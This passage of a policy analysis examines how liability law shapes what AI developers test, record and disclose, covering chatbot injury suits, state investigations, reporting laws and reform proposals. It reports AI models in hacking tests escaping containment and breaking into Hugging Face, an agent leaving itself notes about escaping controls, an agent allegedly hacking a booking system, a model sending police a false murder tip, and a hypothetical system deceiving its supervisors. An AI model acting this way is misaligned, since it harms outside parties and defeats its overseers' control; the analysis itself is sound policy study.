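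Lower penalties for self-reporting work best for violations that a company does not mind admitting. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* reports that after a case against Hewlett-Packard drew attention to a rule on notifying the government about chemical exports, companies disclosed more than 10,000 violations of it. Admitting to a missing export notice is unlikely to lead an injured customer to sue, whereas disclosing a study like DuPont's could bring thousands of lawsuits. EPA's *Compliance Incentives Programs* accordingly describes pairing lower penalties with a greater risk of enforcement for companies that do not take part. That threat is credible only if the regulator can find out what a company knows in some other way, such as through inspections, whistleblowers or the files from a lawsuit.

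The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What it rewards | Measured result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery in lawsuits | Finding evidence that helps one plaintiff | Safety evidence under seal in 55 of 115 mass cases | Plaintiffs often trade secrecy for a quicker settlement |
| Shareholder suits over silence | Telling investors early | 2.5 forecasts a year instead of 3.5 where suits became harder | Companies may prefer statements that nobody can check |
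| Protected aviation reports | Admitting one's own mistake | Around 100,000 reports a year; effect on accidents unknown | Does not reduce a manufacturer's liability |
| Hospital disclosure with compensation | Admitting fault before a suit | Michigan lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters | Claims were also falling elsewhere in the state |
| State audit privileges | Inspecting one's own sites | No clear increase in audits | Can hide violations from victims and regulators |
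| Chemical amnesty with capped fines | Handing over old studies by a deadline | 11,000 studies, four times the previous fifteen years' total | Missed some of the most damaging evidence |

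## What can AI developers be sued for, and what must they report?

By early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided whether the maker of a chatbot must pay for a user's death or injury. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced about two dozen suits over such harms in July, and plaintiffs' lawyers told a San Francisco judge that the number could soon reach 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Nine states have also sued the company. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest developers to report some dangers to the authorities.

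### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, while a company that provides a service usually owes its customers only reasonable care. Chatbot makers have therefore argued that they do not sell a product. The leading case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming obsessed, she said, with a chatbot on the company's Character.AI app. The company argued that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida rejected that argument and let the claim go ahead.

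The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains the ruling's limit. The app counts as a product if the defect is in its design, but not if the complaint is about the ideas or expression in its replies. A missing age check is a matter of design. A single cruel reply is harder to classify, because a chatbot's replies are both its speech and the result of how the company built it. The ruling came from a trial court at an early stage, so other courts need not follow it, and Character Technologies settled before a jury could hear the case.

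Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have also refused to apply Section 230 to chatbots. This federal law protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker has a weaker claim to that protection because users don't write the chatbot's responses.

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and missing warnings. They allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This argument is promising under the usual test for a design defect, because OpenAI would find it hard to dismiss a safeguard it already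 uses elsewhere as impractical. OpenAI answered that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". If discovery turns up such warnings and shows that senior managers read them, the plaintiffs will have the kind of evidence that supports punitive damages. If staff raised no such concerns, or raised them only in conversation, the plaintiffs will have to argue that the company should have known of the problem.

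In February 2026 a judge took a step toward bringing twelve of the California cases before a single court. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The lawyers who asked for coordination expected discovery to cover terabytes of data. Coordination spares OpenAI from answering the same demands a dozen times, but it also lets every plaintiff use what one of them finds.

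### Victims who never used the product

In August 2025, a ChatGPT user killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut, and then himself. Her heirs say that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions about her. They sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California court, and the son's estate sued separately in a federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the estate's case because the state case might not settle every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His order therefore gives little idea of who will win.

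OpenAI makes a different argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The court's answer will also matter when criminals use an AI model to help carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, because those victims would have no relationship with the developer either. A developer whose own tests had shown that its model could help with such an attack would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

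In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that courts that think AI is socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while nobody agrees on what careful testing involves. The Florida ruling shows that strict liability claims can survive a first challenge, but they are more likely to succeed over a consumer app's missing safeguards than over a general model's hidden abilities.

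It is also unclear who should pay. The developer, the cloud provider, the business that adapted the model and the user who gave it a task may all have contributed to the harm. In one Australian case Axios describes, a man asked an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

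### A test that broke into another company

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal model with their usual safeguards reduced. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face said they had gained access to a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials.

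On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the company to preserve documents, internal messages, model logs and records of similar tests, according to Knowles (2026), in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*. The demand also covered notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. Deleting records after such a letter is much riskier, because the company can expect a court to ask why it did so. A developer's models also write many of its records, so telling staff not to take notes would hide less than it did at General Motors.

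The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to protect employees who report dangerous conduct, and to stop this kind of test until it could show that it can contain the models. The test itself caused the break-in, so the second request is not clearly a penalty for looking for dangers, though it could be read as one. A chemical company that leaked a poison while studying it would get a similar letter.

Several investigations followed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware served subpoenas on OpenAI. Baker (2026) reported Delaware's in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Officials can use an investigative subpoena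 to obtain a company's files before anyone sues, and without an injured plaintiff.

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued on 14 October. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, and some want limits on self-improving models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Consumer protection law prohibits the misleading statement itself, so a state does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case.

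In September, Florida also asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after that filing and would resume only with more safeguards in place. This is the clearest sign so far of a developer changing its conduct during a lawsuit, but the lawsuit may not have been the cause, because OpenAI was also dealing with the break-in and several regulators at the time.

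### Using the companies' warnings against them

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a court to stop these developers from building or releasing anything more capable than their best systems on that date, and from letting AI direct research into stronger AI. They ask for no damages. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful or unfair business practices.

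Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* takes much of its evidence from the defendants. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. It also cites a document that Anthropic filed two days before the complaint, in preparation for selling shares to the public, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

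That last example shows how two kinds of liability can conflict. Anthropic made the disclosure that securities law encourages, and within two days its opponents were using it in a suit to stop its work. Staying silent would have been no safer, because a shareholder could have sued over the omission.

The nonprofits also list incidents in which AI agents acted without permission, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had itself disclosed the false tip in an October review of its models' unintended actions. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have become public whatever OpenAI did, because Hugging Face published its own findings. A developer has more control over whether an incident becomes public when only its own staff have noticed it.

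The plaintiffs face several obstacles. Private parties who sue under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they have lost money or property themselves, which is a problem for groups whose main complaint is about a future catastrophe. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but the case for such a sweeping order much weaker. He notes that engineers manage the risks of aircraft and medicines without being able to predict everything about them. There had been no ruling by mid-November.

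Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate suit alleging that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. A company that wants to wait for its rivals before releasing a dangerous model must therefore consider competition law too.

### The European directive

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product, a question American courts are still arguing over. This includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. The directive excludes information as such, so European courts may also have trouble separating an app's design from its content.

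Liability under the directive is strict. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was at fault. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of private property or the destruction of personal data. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive even if the break-in had happened in Europe in 2027.

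European courts have traditionally given plaintiffs far less access to a company's files than American discovery does. The directive narrows the gap by letting claimants ask the court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, once they have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

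Suppose an AI assistant that controls a house's heating turns it off on a cold night, and the cold puts the owner in hospital. She shows the court her medical records and the temperature log, and asks for the maker's test results. If the maker refuses to hand them over, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused her injury. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

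A maker that never ran the tests has nothing to withhold, but the directive still helps the owner. If technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. This reduces the maker's advantage from not testing, though she still needs some evidence that a defect is likely.

A company can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company cannot defend itself by saying it did not look. Member states may keep existing national rules that hold companies liable even when the defect could not have been discovered, but any new rule of that kind must be limited to particular types of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate.

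### What developers must report

The American laws apply mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took a very large amount of computing to train. The four sets of rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who receives it | Use in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summarise risks from models used internally | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority such as the police in urgent cases | Anyone can quote the published documents. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the law does not stop a plaintiff from seeking the company's copy |
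| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Only the state can sue over a breach. The act offers no general protection from injury suits |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general models | Track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information, but a court can order the company to disclose its own evidence |
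| White House accord, signed on 29 September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December | No law requires a report to the public | Voluntary. Audit papers are open to discovery unless they are privileged |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries after somebody steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or after the developer loses control of it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows an increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke deception.

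The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the last category could apply. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the models' escape counted. So a company that reports only what the law clearly requires could leave out one of the most serious incidents of the year.

The European rules are broader. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that requires them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. Meta has refused to sign it. After the Hugging Face incident, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, but legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such cases, according to Bot Mutiny. The doubt matters most for models that a company uses only internally.

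California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

None of these laws gives reports the protection that American pilots' reports get, and the two state laws have no rule like the one that generally keeps mandatory medical device reports out of injury trials. A developer that reports an incident to California creates a dated record, written by its own staff, of what it knew. But SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, so a manager who keeps quiet cannot be sure that the staff will stay quiet too.

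The White House accord has less legal force. Reuters reported in December 2026 that its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A signatory that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord. But a state could argue that a public promise about safety misled consumers, much as eight states already argue about ChatGPT.

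### Bills that would add or remove liability

In the autumn of 2026 a bipartisan group of US senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI models that are misused. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. An earlier bipartisan bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue over defective designs and missing warnings. It would settle the argument that AI systems are not products, which Character Technologies lost in Florida but other developers can still make elsewhere.

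Other bills offer developers a safe harbour from liability if they publish safety information. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer makes a mistake with its product. To qualify, the developer would have to publish and update documents on how the model works and where it fails. Reckless developers would get no protection. A doctor who relied on the model would remain liable to the patient, so the bill would move liability toward the person who can check the model's answer.

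Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, goes further and would protect the developers of the most advanced models from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Neither this bill nor the RISE Act appears to have become law.

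The Illinois bill would protect a developer only when the harm is very large. If a model's careless design contributed to one death, the family could sue as before, but if it contributed to 100, the developer could use its published reports as a defense. A developer that published a report after barely looking for a dangerous capability would get the same protection as one that had searched hard, unless a court found the less careful one reckless.

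## What does the record predict about AI labs?

An AI lab can publish a long safety report without having looked very hard for dangers. The history of other industries gives some idea of how thoroughly labs will investigate as lawsuits multiply, what they will write down, and whom they will tell. It predicts some of these choices better than others, because AI labs differ from car makers and cigarette companies in what they know, what they publish and how much harm they could do.

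### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Labs will probably keep running the tests that their rivals run, but put too little effort into looking for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of negligence. Conversely, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a lab that does the usual red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) is unlikely to be liable if a criminal later misuses the model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

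Weil may overstate how well the usual tests protect a lab. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling that a tugboat's owners were careless to sail without a working radio, although many others did the same. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. Everyone already knew what a radio was for, but a court would find it much harder to say what a lab should have spent on testing for an ability that no model had ever shown.

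The historical evidence that liability encourages standard tests is stronger than the evidence that it discourages unusual ones. Doctors on military bases ordered fewer diagnostic tests for soldiers, who could not sue them, so the threat of a lawsuit seems to encourage standard tests. The evidence on unusual tests comes mainly from cigarette makers, whose lawyers steered scientists away from research on disease, and from Wagner's work on toxic chemicals. Cigarette makers were an extreme case because they could not make their product safe. But Merck and Eli Lilly ran large studies of their medicines despite the risk that plaintiffs would read the results.

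AI labs also have a commercial reason to test. A lab that measures how well its model finds software flaws learns how useful the model would be to security firms as well as criminals, so not testing would cost it sales. That reason is weaker for abilities with few paying customers, such as planning the release of a pathogen, and for tendencies such as deceiving the people who supervise the model.

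A lab gains less by not testing its models if a government might test them instead and find what the lab missed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on 4 August 2026, eleven weeks before Anthropic published its own analysis.

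Neither the market nor outside testers can make a lab pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the lab is worth. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system with a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $2 billion. If the developer could pay at most $100 billion, its own expected loss would be only $200 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $500 million on testing and fixing the system, although society would gain four times that amount. Cigarette makers had also caused more harm than they could pay for, which gave them a reason to fight every case.

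A gap between outside testers' findings and a lab's own reports is a warning sign. If the testers keep finding kinds of danger that the lab never tested for, the lab probably isn't looking beyond the standard list. A cut in testing is harder to interpret. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, and the UK institute no longer allows it by default. These restrictions protect outsiders from the tests, but they may also hide what a model would do once connected.

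### Recording the results

The best-supported prediction is that people at AI labs will write more cautiously as lawsuits multiply. GM taught its staff which words to avoid, and tobacco companies disguised research as legal advice. These examples show that fear of legal discovery changed what people wrote, though they can't show how common such practices were.

Lawyers are already advising AI companies on this problem. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, warn that good red-teaming produces many documents that a plaintiff could use to show that a company knew about a flaw and did too little about it. They suggest two teams. One tests the model's general performance, and its reports get no special protection. The other works for outside lawyers, looks for legal risks such as copyright infringement or discrimination,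 and keeps its findings privileged. The retailer Target ran two such investigations after a theft of customer data, and a court accepted that the one run for its lawyers was privileged. At the time of the paper, no court had ruled on privilege for AI red-teaming.

Privilege covers the report but not the facts in it, so a plaintiff's lawyer could still ask an engineer under oath what the model did. Privilege may do more harm inside the company. Eichen and colleagues advise sharing privileged findings with as few employees as possible, which makes it less likely that a warning reaches someone who could fix the model. At GM, the explanation of the ignition crashes similarly stayed in the legal department. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found a similar problem in cybersecurity, where lawyers in charge of the response to a data breach often told technical investigators not to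 write a final report.

Two of the largest AI developers have faced accusations of this kind over other products. In the US antitrust case over Google's search engine, the Justice Department showed that Google had trained employees to hold sensitive conversations in chats that were automatically deleted after 24 hours. The judge criticised the practice in 2024 but imposed no penalty.

In September 2025 current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on harm to children in its virtual reality products. Meta replied that the claims relied on selected documents and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people. A month later a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or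 limit findings about harm to teenagers. Meta called those discussions routine. During a later trial over whether Meta hid social media's harms, states asked a federal judge to make it review all its privilege claims again, according to Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*. This evidence shows how the legal departments at Google and Meta have handled similar risks, but not what either company does with tests of AI models.

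AI labs' computers also log what models do, which creates records that nobody has to decide to write. GM's investigators had no such record of the meetings at which nobody took notes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August Anthropic found a fourth case, dating from January, after preparing more transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found no other case as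 serious.

Logs are useful only if somebody reads them, and the January break-in went unnoticed for seven months. They also record what a model did, but punitive damages depend on what managers knew. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Each alert could later help prove that somebody knew what the model had tried to do, so a lab that feared legal discovery above all would run fewer monitors or delete its logs sooner. Anthropic instead expanded its monitoring after the break-ins.

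Some people who worry about AI risk want lab employees to use companies' fear of legal discovery. They argue that a single email warning of a danger can make a company much more cautious, because ignoring it would look terrible in court. They call this the 6D effect, for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". The argument works in theory, since a written warning raises the damages for leaving a fault alone, but it has often failed in practice. Ford's executives had the results of the Pinto crash tests, and outside lawyers had warned GM about punitive damages before it recalled the cars. However, companies that act on a warning seldom end up in court, so there could be many successes that nobody hears about.

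An employee who raises a concern only in conversation can still testify about it later, although a manager may claim not to remember it. If employees wrote down every guess, the lab would have to pay lawyers to explain the false alarms, and serious warnings would be easier to miss among them.

Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough records protect a company. They cite a study in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that well-documented safety management can reduce a nuclear operator's liability. Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies for careful risk analysis, but those companies had all refused to make the repair, and a record of a danger that the company fixed is very different evidence.

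The suits against OpenAI could soon give the first direct evidence of whether liability makes AI labs more secretive, because a company that withholds documents as privileged must list and describe them. If OpenAI's list includes many test results, as RJR's included smoking research, its lawyers may be commissioning safety work to keep it out of court.

### Telling regulators

Labs will probably report the incidents the law clearly names and leave out many that it doesn't. Drug companies sent about a tenth of their urgent reports late, and Honda left out 60 percent of the death and injury claims it should have reported. GM filed thousands of reports without disclosing the faulty switch. These cases are good evidence that companies report late and incompletely, but not that lawsuits are the reason.

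An AI incident can fall outside every reporting deadline. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, during a test in which it made up tasks to carry out on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic first told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after the tip and two days before publishing its own account, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the delay. California's 15-day limit almost certainly did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

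Fear of a lawsuit is a poor explanation for the delay. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so Anthropic was unlikely to owe anyone much in damages. Part of the 81 days also passed before Anthropic noticed what the model had done. The case is better evidence that a lab can lose track of its models than that it hides what they do. Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified each government agency whose website was involved in the incidents it had found.

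A conflict between reporting and legal privilege may matter more in future. Eichen and colleagues warn that a company that shares part of a privileged report with a regulator may also lose protection for related documents. They conclude that the safest course is to tell regulators and the public nothing from the tests, or as little as possible. A lab that wants to follow this advice and obey California's law has a reason to report an incident without the test results that would explain it.

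From 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents that developers report to it. Researchers could compare the summary with incidents that victims, journalists and government testers have uncovered. A summary with few incidents would be worrying, because Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits suing the labs cite reports from 2026 that several companies were investigating thousands of cases of models acting without human control. The comparison would be rough because many of these cases would not meet California's definition of an incident.

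### Telling the public

Cigarette makers publicly denied a danger that their own scientists accepted, whereas AI labs warn about dangers that many outsiders doubt. The labs also publish some of their failures. OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models in September 2026, and Anthropic published four accounts of incidents between July and October. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the estimate alongside an independent review by METR.

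This openness creates legal risk. Five weeks after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the nonprofits used it in their complaint. VandeHei and Allen (2026) predict in their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, that company lawyers will push executives to tone down their warnings. They argue that the most candid companies produce the most useful evidence against themselves.

The column also gives the counterargument that a lab can tell a jury it spoke openly about the dangers and worked hard to protect users. This defence should work best against punitive damages, because a company that warns people and adds safeguards is hard to accuse of consciously disregarding their safety. It would not help a lab that described a danger and then released the model without doing anything about it.

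Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that public warnings from AI experts and companies already help to show that serious misuse is foreseeable. Another speech about catastrophe therefore adds little to what a lab might owe, while a detailed account of a fault in a product that people are using could add a lot. Labs are more likely to publish less about particular faults than to stop giving speeches, so their speeches are a poor measure of their openness.

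The historical support for this is modest and comes mainly from Robinson and colleagues' small study of environmental disclosure. The number of people already hurt may matter more, because a warning can prompt them to sue. Few people so far can trace an injury to an AI-assisted weapon or cyberattack, whereas families are already suing over chatbots. If fear of lawsuits makes labs less open, they will probably become guarded about harm to vulnerable users before hacking or biological weapons.

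Employees make it harder for companies to keep secrets. In 2024 OpenAI dropped agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company, after former staff and journalists exposed the terms. Whistleblowers also revealed some of the tobacco industry's most damaging documents, but only after decades of denial by the industry.

Labs also withhold information for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations whose websites Claude had misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some details about weapons should stay secret for similar reasons. But a lab worried about being sued could also claim to be protecting security, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. For a risk report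 on another model, Anthropic planned to show the hidden passages to technical staff and some outside reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. This check is useful if the reviewers can say publicly that a cut was unjustified.

The clearest sign of growing caution would be a change in what a lab publishes from one model to the next. If the lab replaces failure rates with descriptions of its policies, or drops a test on which the previous model did badly, its lawyers may have gained influence. These changes should appear first in the results on self-harm and young users.

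### Which liability rules reward a lab for knowing?

Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits to control AI risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use them to supplement regulation. They worry that negligence law could discourage labs from investigating or documenting risks. To counter this, they suggest that legislatures could require the investigations, treat them as evidence that the lab took care, or replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks.

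The first remedy rewards knowledge if regulators can tell what labs should look for, which was difficult even with bicycle brakes. The second rewards a lab for running tests, but it could also reward a shallow search unless courts judge its quality. The third removes the advantage of ignorance if victims can prove what injured them. But as van der Merwe and colleagues note, someone whose bank login a criminal has stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved.

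Weil would rely mainly on liability. He would make developers strictly liable and add punitive damages when an accident suggests that something far worse could have happened. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, each participant would receive another $20 million. The total, $2 billion, equals the expected loss from the catastrophe.

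Weil would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for these awards, which would remove the strongest legal reward for ignorance. A lab facing a $2 billion award would also have good reason to find the danger before release. But if it estimated the risk at 0.2 percent and released the system anyway, plaintiffs could use that estimate to calculate the award they sought. Viscusi's mock jurors tended to start from a company's number and go above it. Weil's proposal could therefore lead labs to test thoroughly but avoid writing down a probability, and his article does not discuss record-keeping.

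Weil's plan also works only if enough near misses reach court. A lab that can pay at most $100 billion would need to face at least ten awards of that size for every $1 trillion catastrophe to pay for the whole risk. Weil accepts that punitive damages would do little about the most extreme risks if near misses are rare. A court would also have to raise the award to 200 times the participants' actual losses, and he acknowledges that courts have resisted high multiples.

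Labs themselves have revealed many of the recent near misses, and Weil's plan could also discourage them from doing so. Aviation regulators encourage pilots to report near misses by promising not to punish them, while Weil's plan would make labs pay heavily for some of theirs. The victims of a serious incident would often find out anyway, as Hugging Face did. But a lab would have less reason to publish an incident whose victims had not noticed, or to tell them what caused it. The plan would therefore work better alongside a legal duty to report near misses, with a separate penalty for hiding them.

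The policy analyst Dean Ball is more worried that lawsuits will hold back useful technology. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he considers giving companies a safe harbour if they meet industry standards for security and risk. This would reward a lab for learning about whatever the standards covered but give it little reason to learn anything else. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that such protections would freeze safety practices while the field is still young.

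Ball's more experimental idea is to let AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and each business customer. Developers that took part would be protected from injury suits. A developer that knew how often its model failed could offer better terms, so the contracts would reward developers for learning about ordinary faults. They would do less for people outside the contract, who would have no say in the terms, though Ball would include provisions to compensate them. He would also require developers to publish basic information about testing and reliability. He says the contracts probably wouldn't cover catastrophes, and he doubts that liability alone makes managers prepare for them.

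Insurance could reward a lab for knowing about a danger without requiring the lab to disclose it publicly. An insurer can ask for test results, charge more for a riskier model or refuse to cover it. Weil would require labs to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A lab could release a model only if it convinced an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover itself, and it would struggle to do either if it had never tested the model.

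Insurers do not always behave like this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) acknowledges that some have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged companies to hide information. An insurer pays when a plaintiff wins, so it may also prefer that a client keep no damaging records. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that the main developers own together. Each lab would then share the cost of the others' disasters and have a reason to ask what their tests had found. Trout would not let a lab meet the requirement with an insurer it owned alone, because the lab could then avoid outside scrutiny.

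Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could price a catastrophe that has never happened, and note that insurers usually cap payouts. Even if an insurer were well informed, the public would have to rely on it to act, much as patients relied on the FDA to read the device reports that only the agency could see.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts judge a developer's care partly from how its system behaves and what safeguards it has. An expert can examine both even if the company wrote nothing down, so a plaintiff could still show that a model had no protection against an obvious misuse. This would reduce what a lab gains from keeping few records, but it would not help a plaintiff show that managers knew about the danger.
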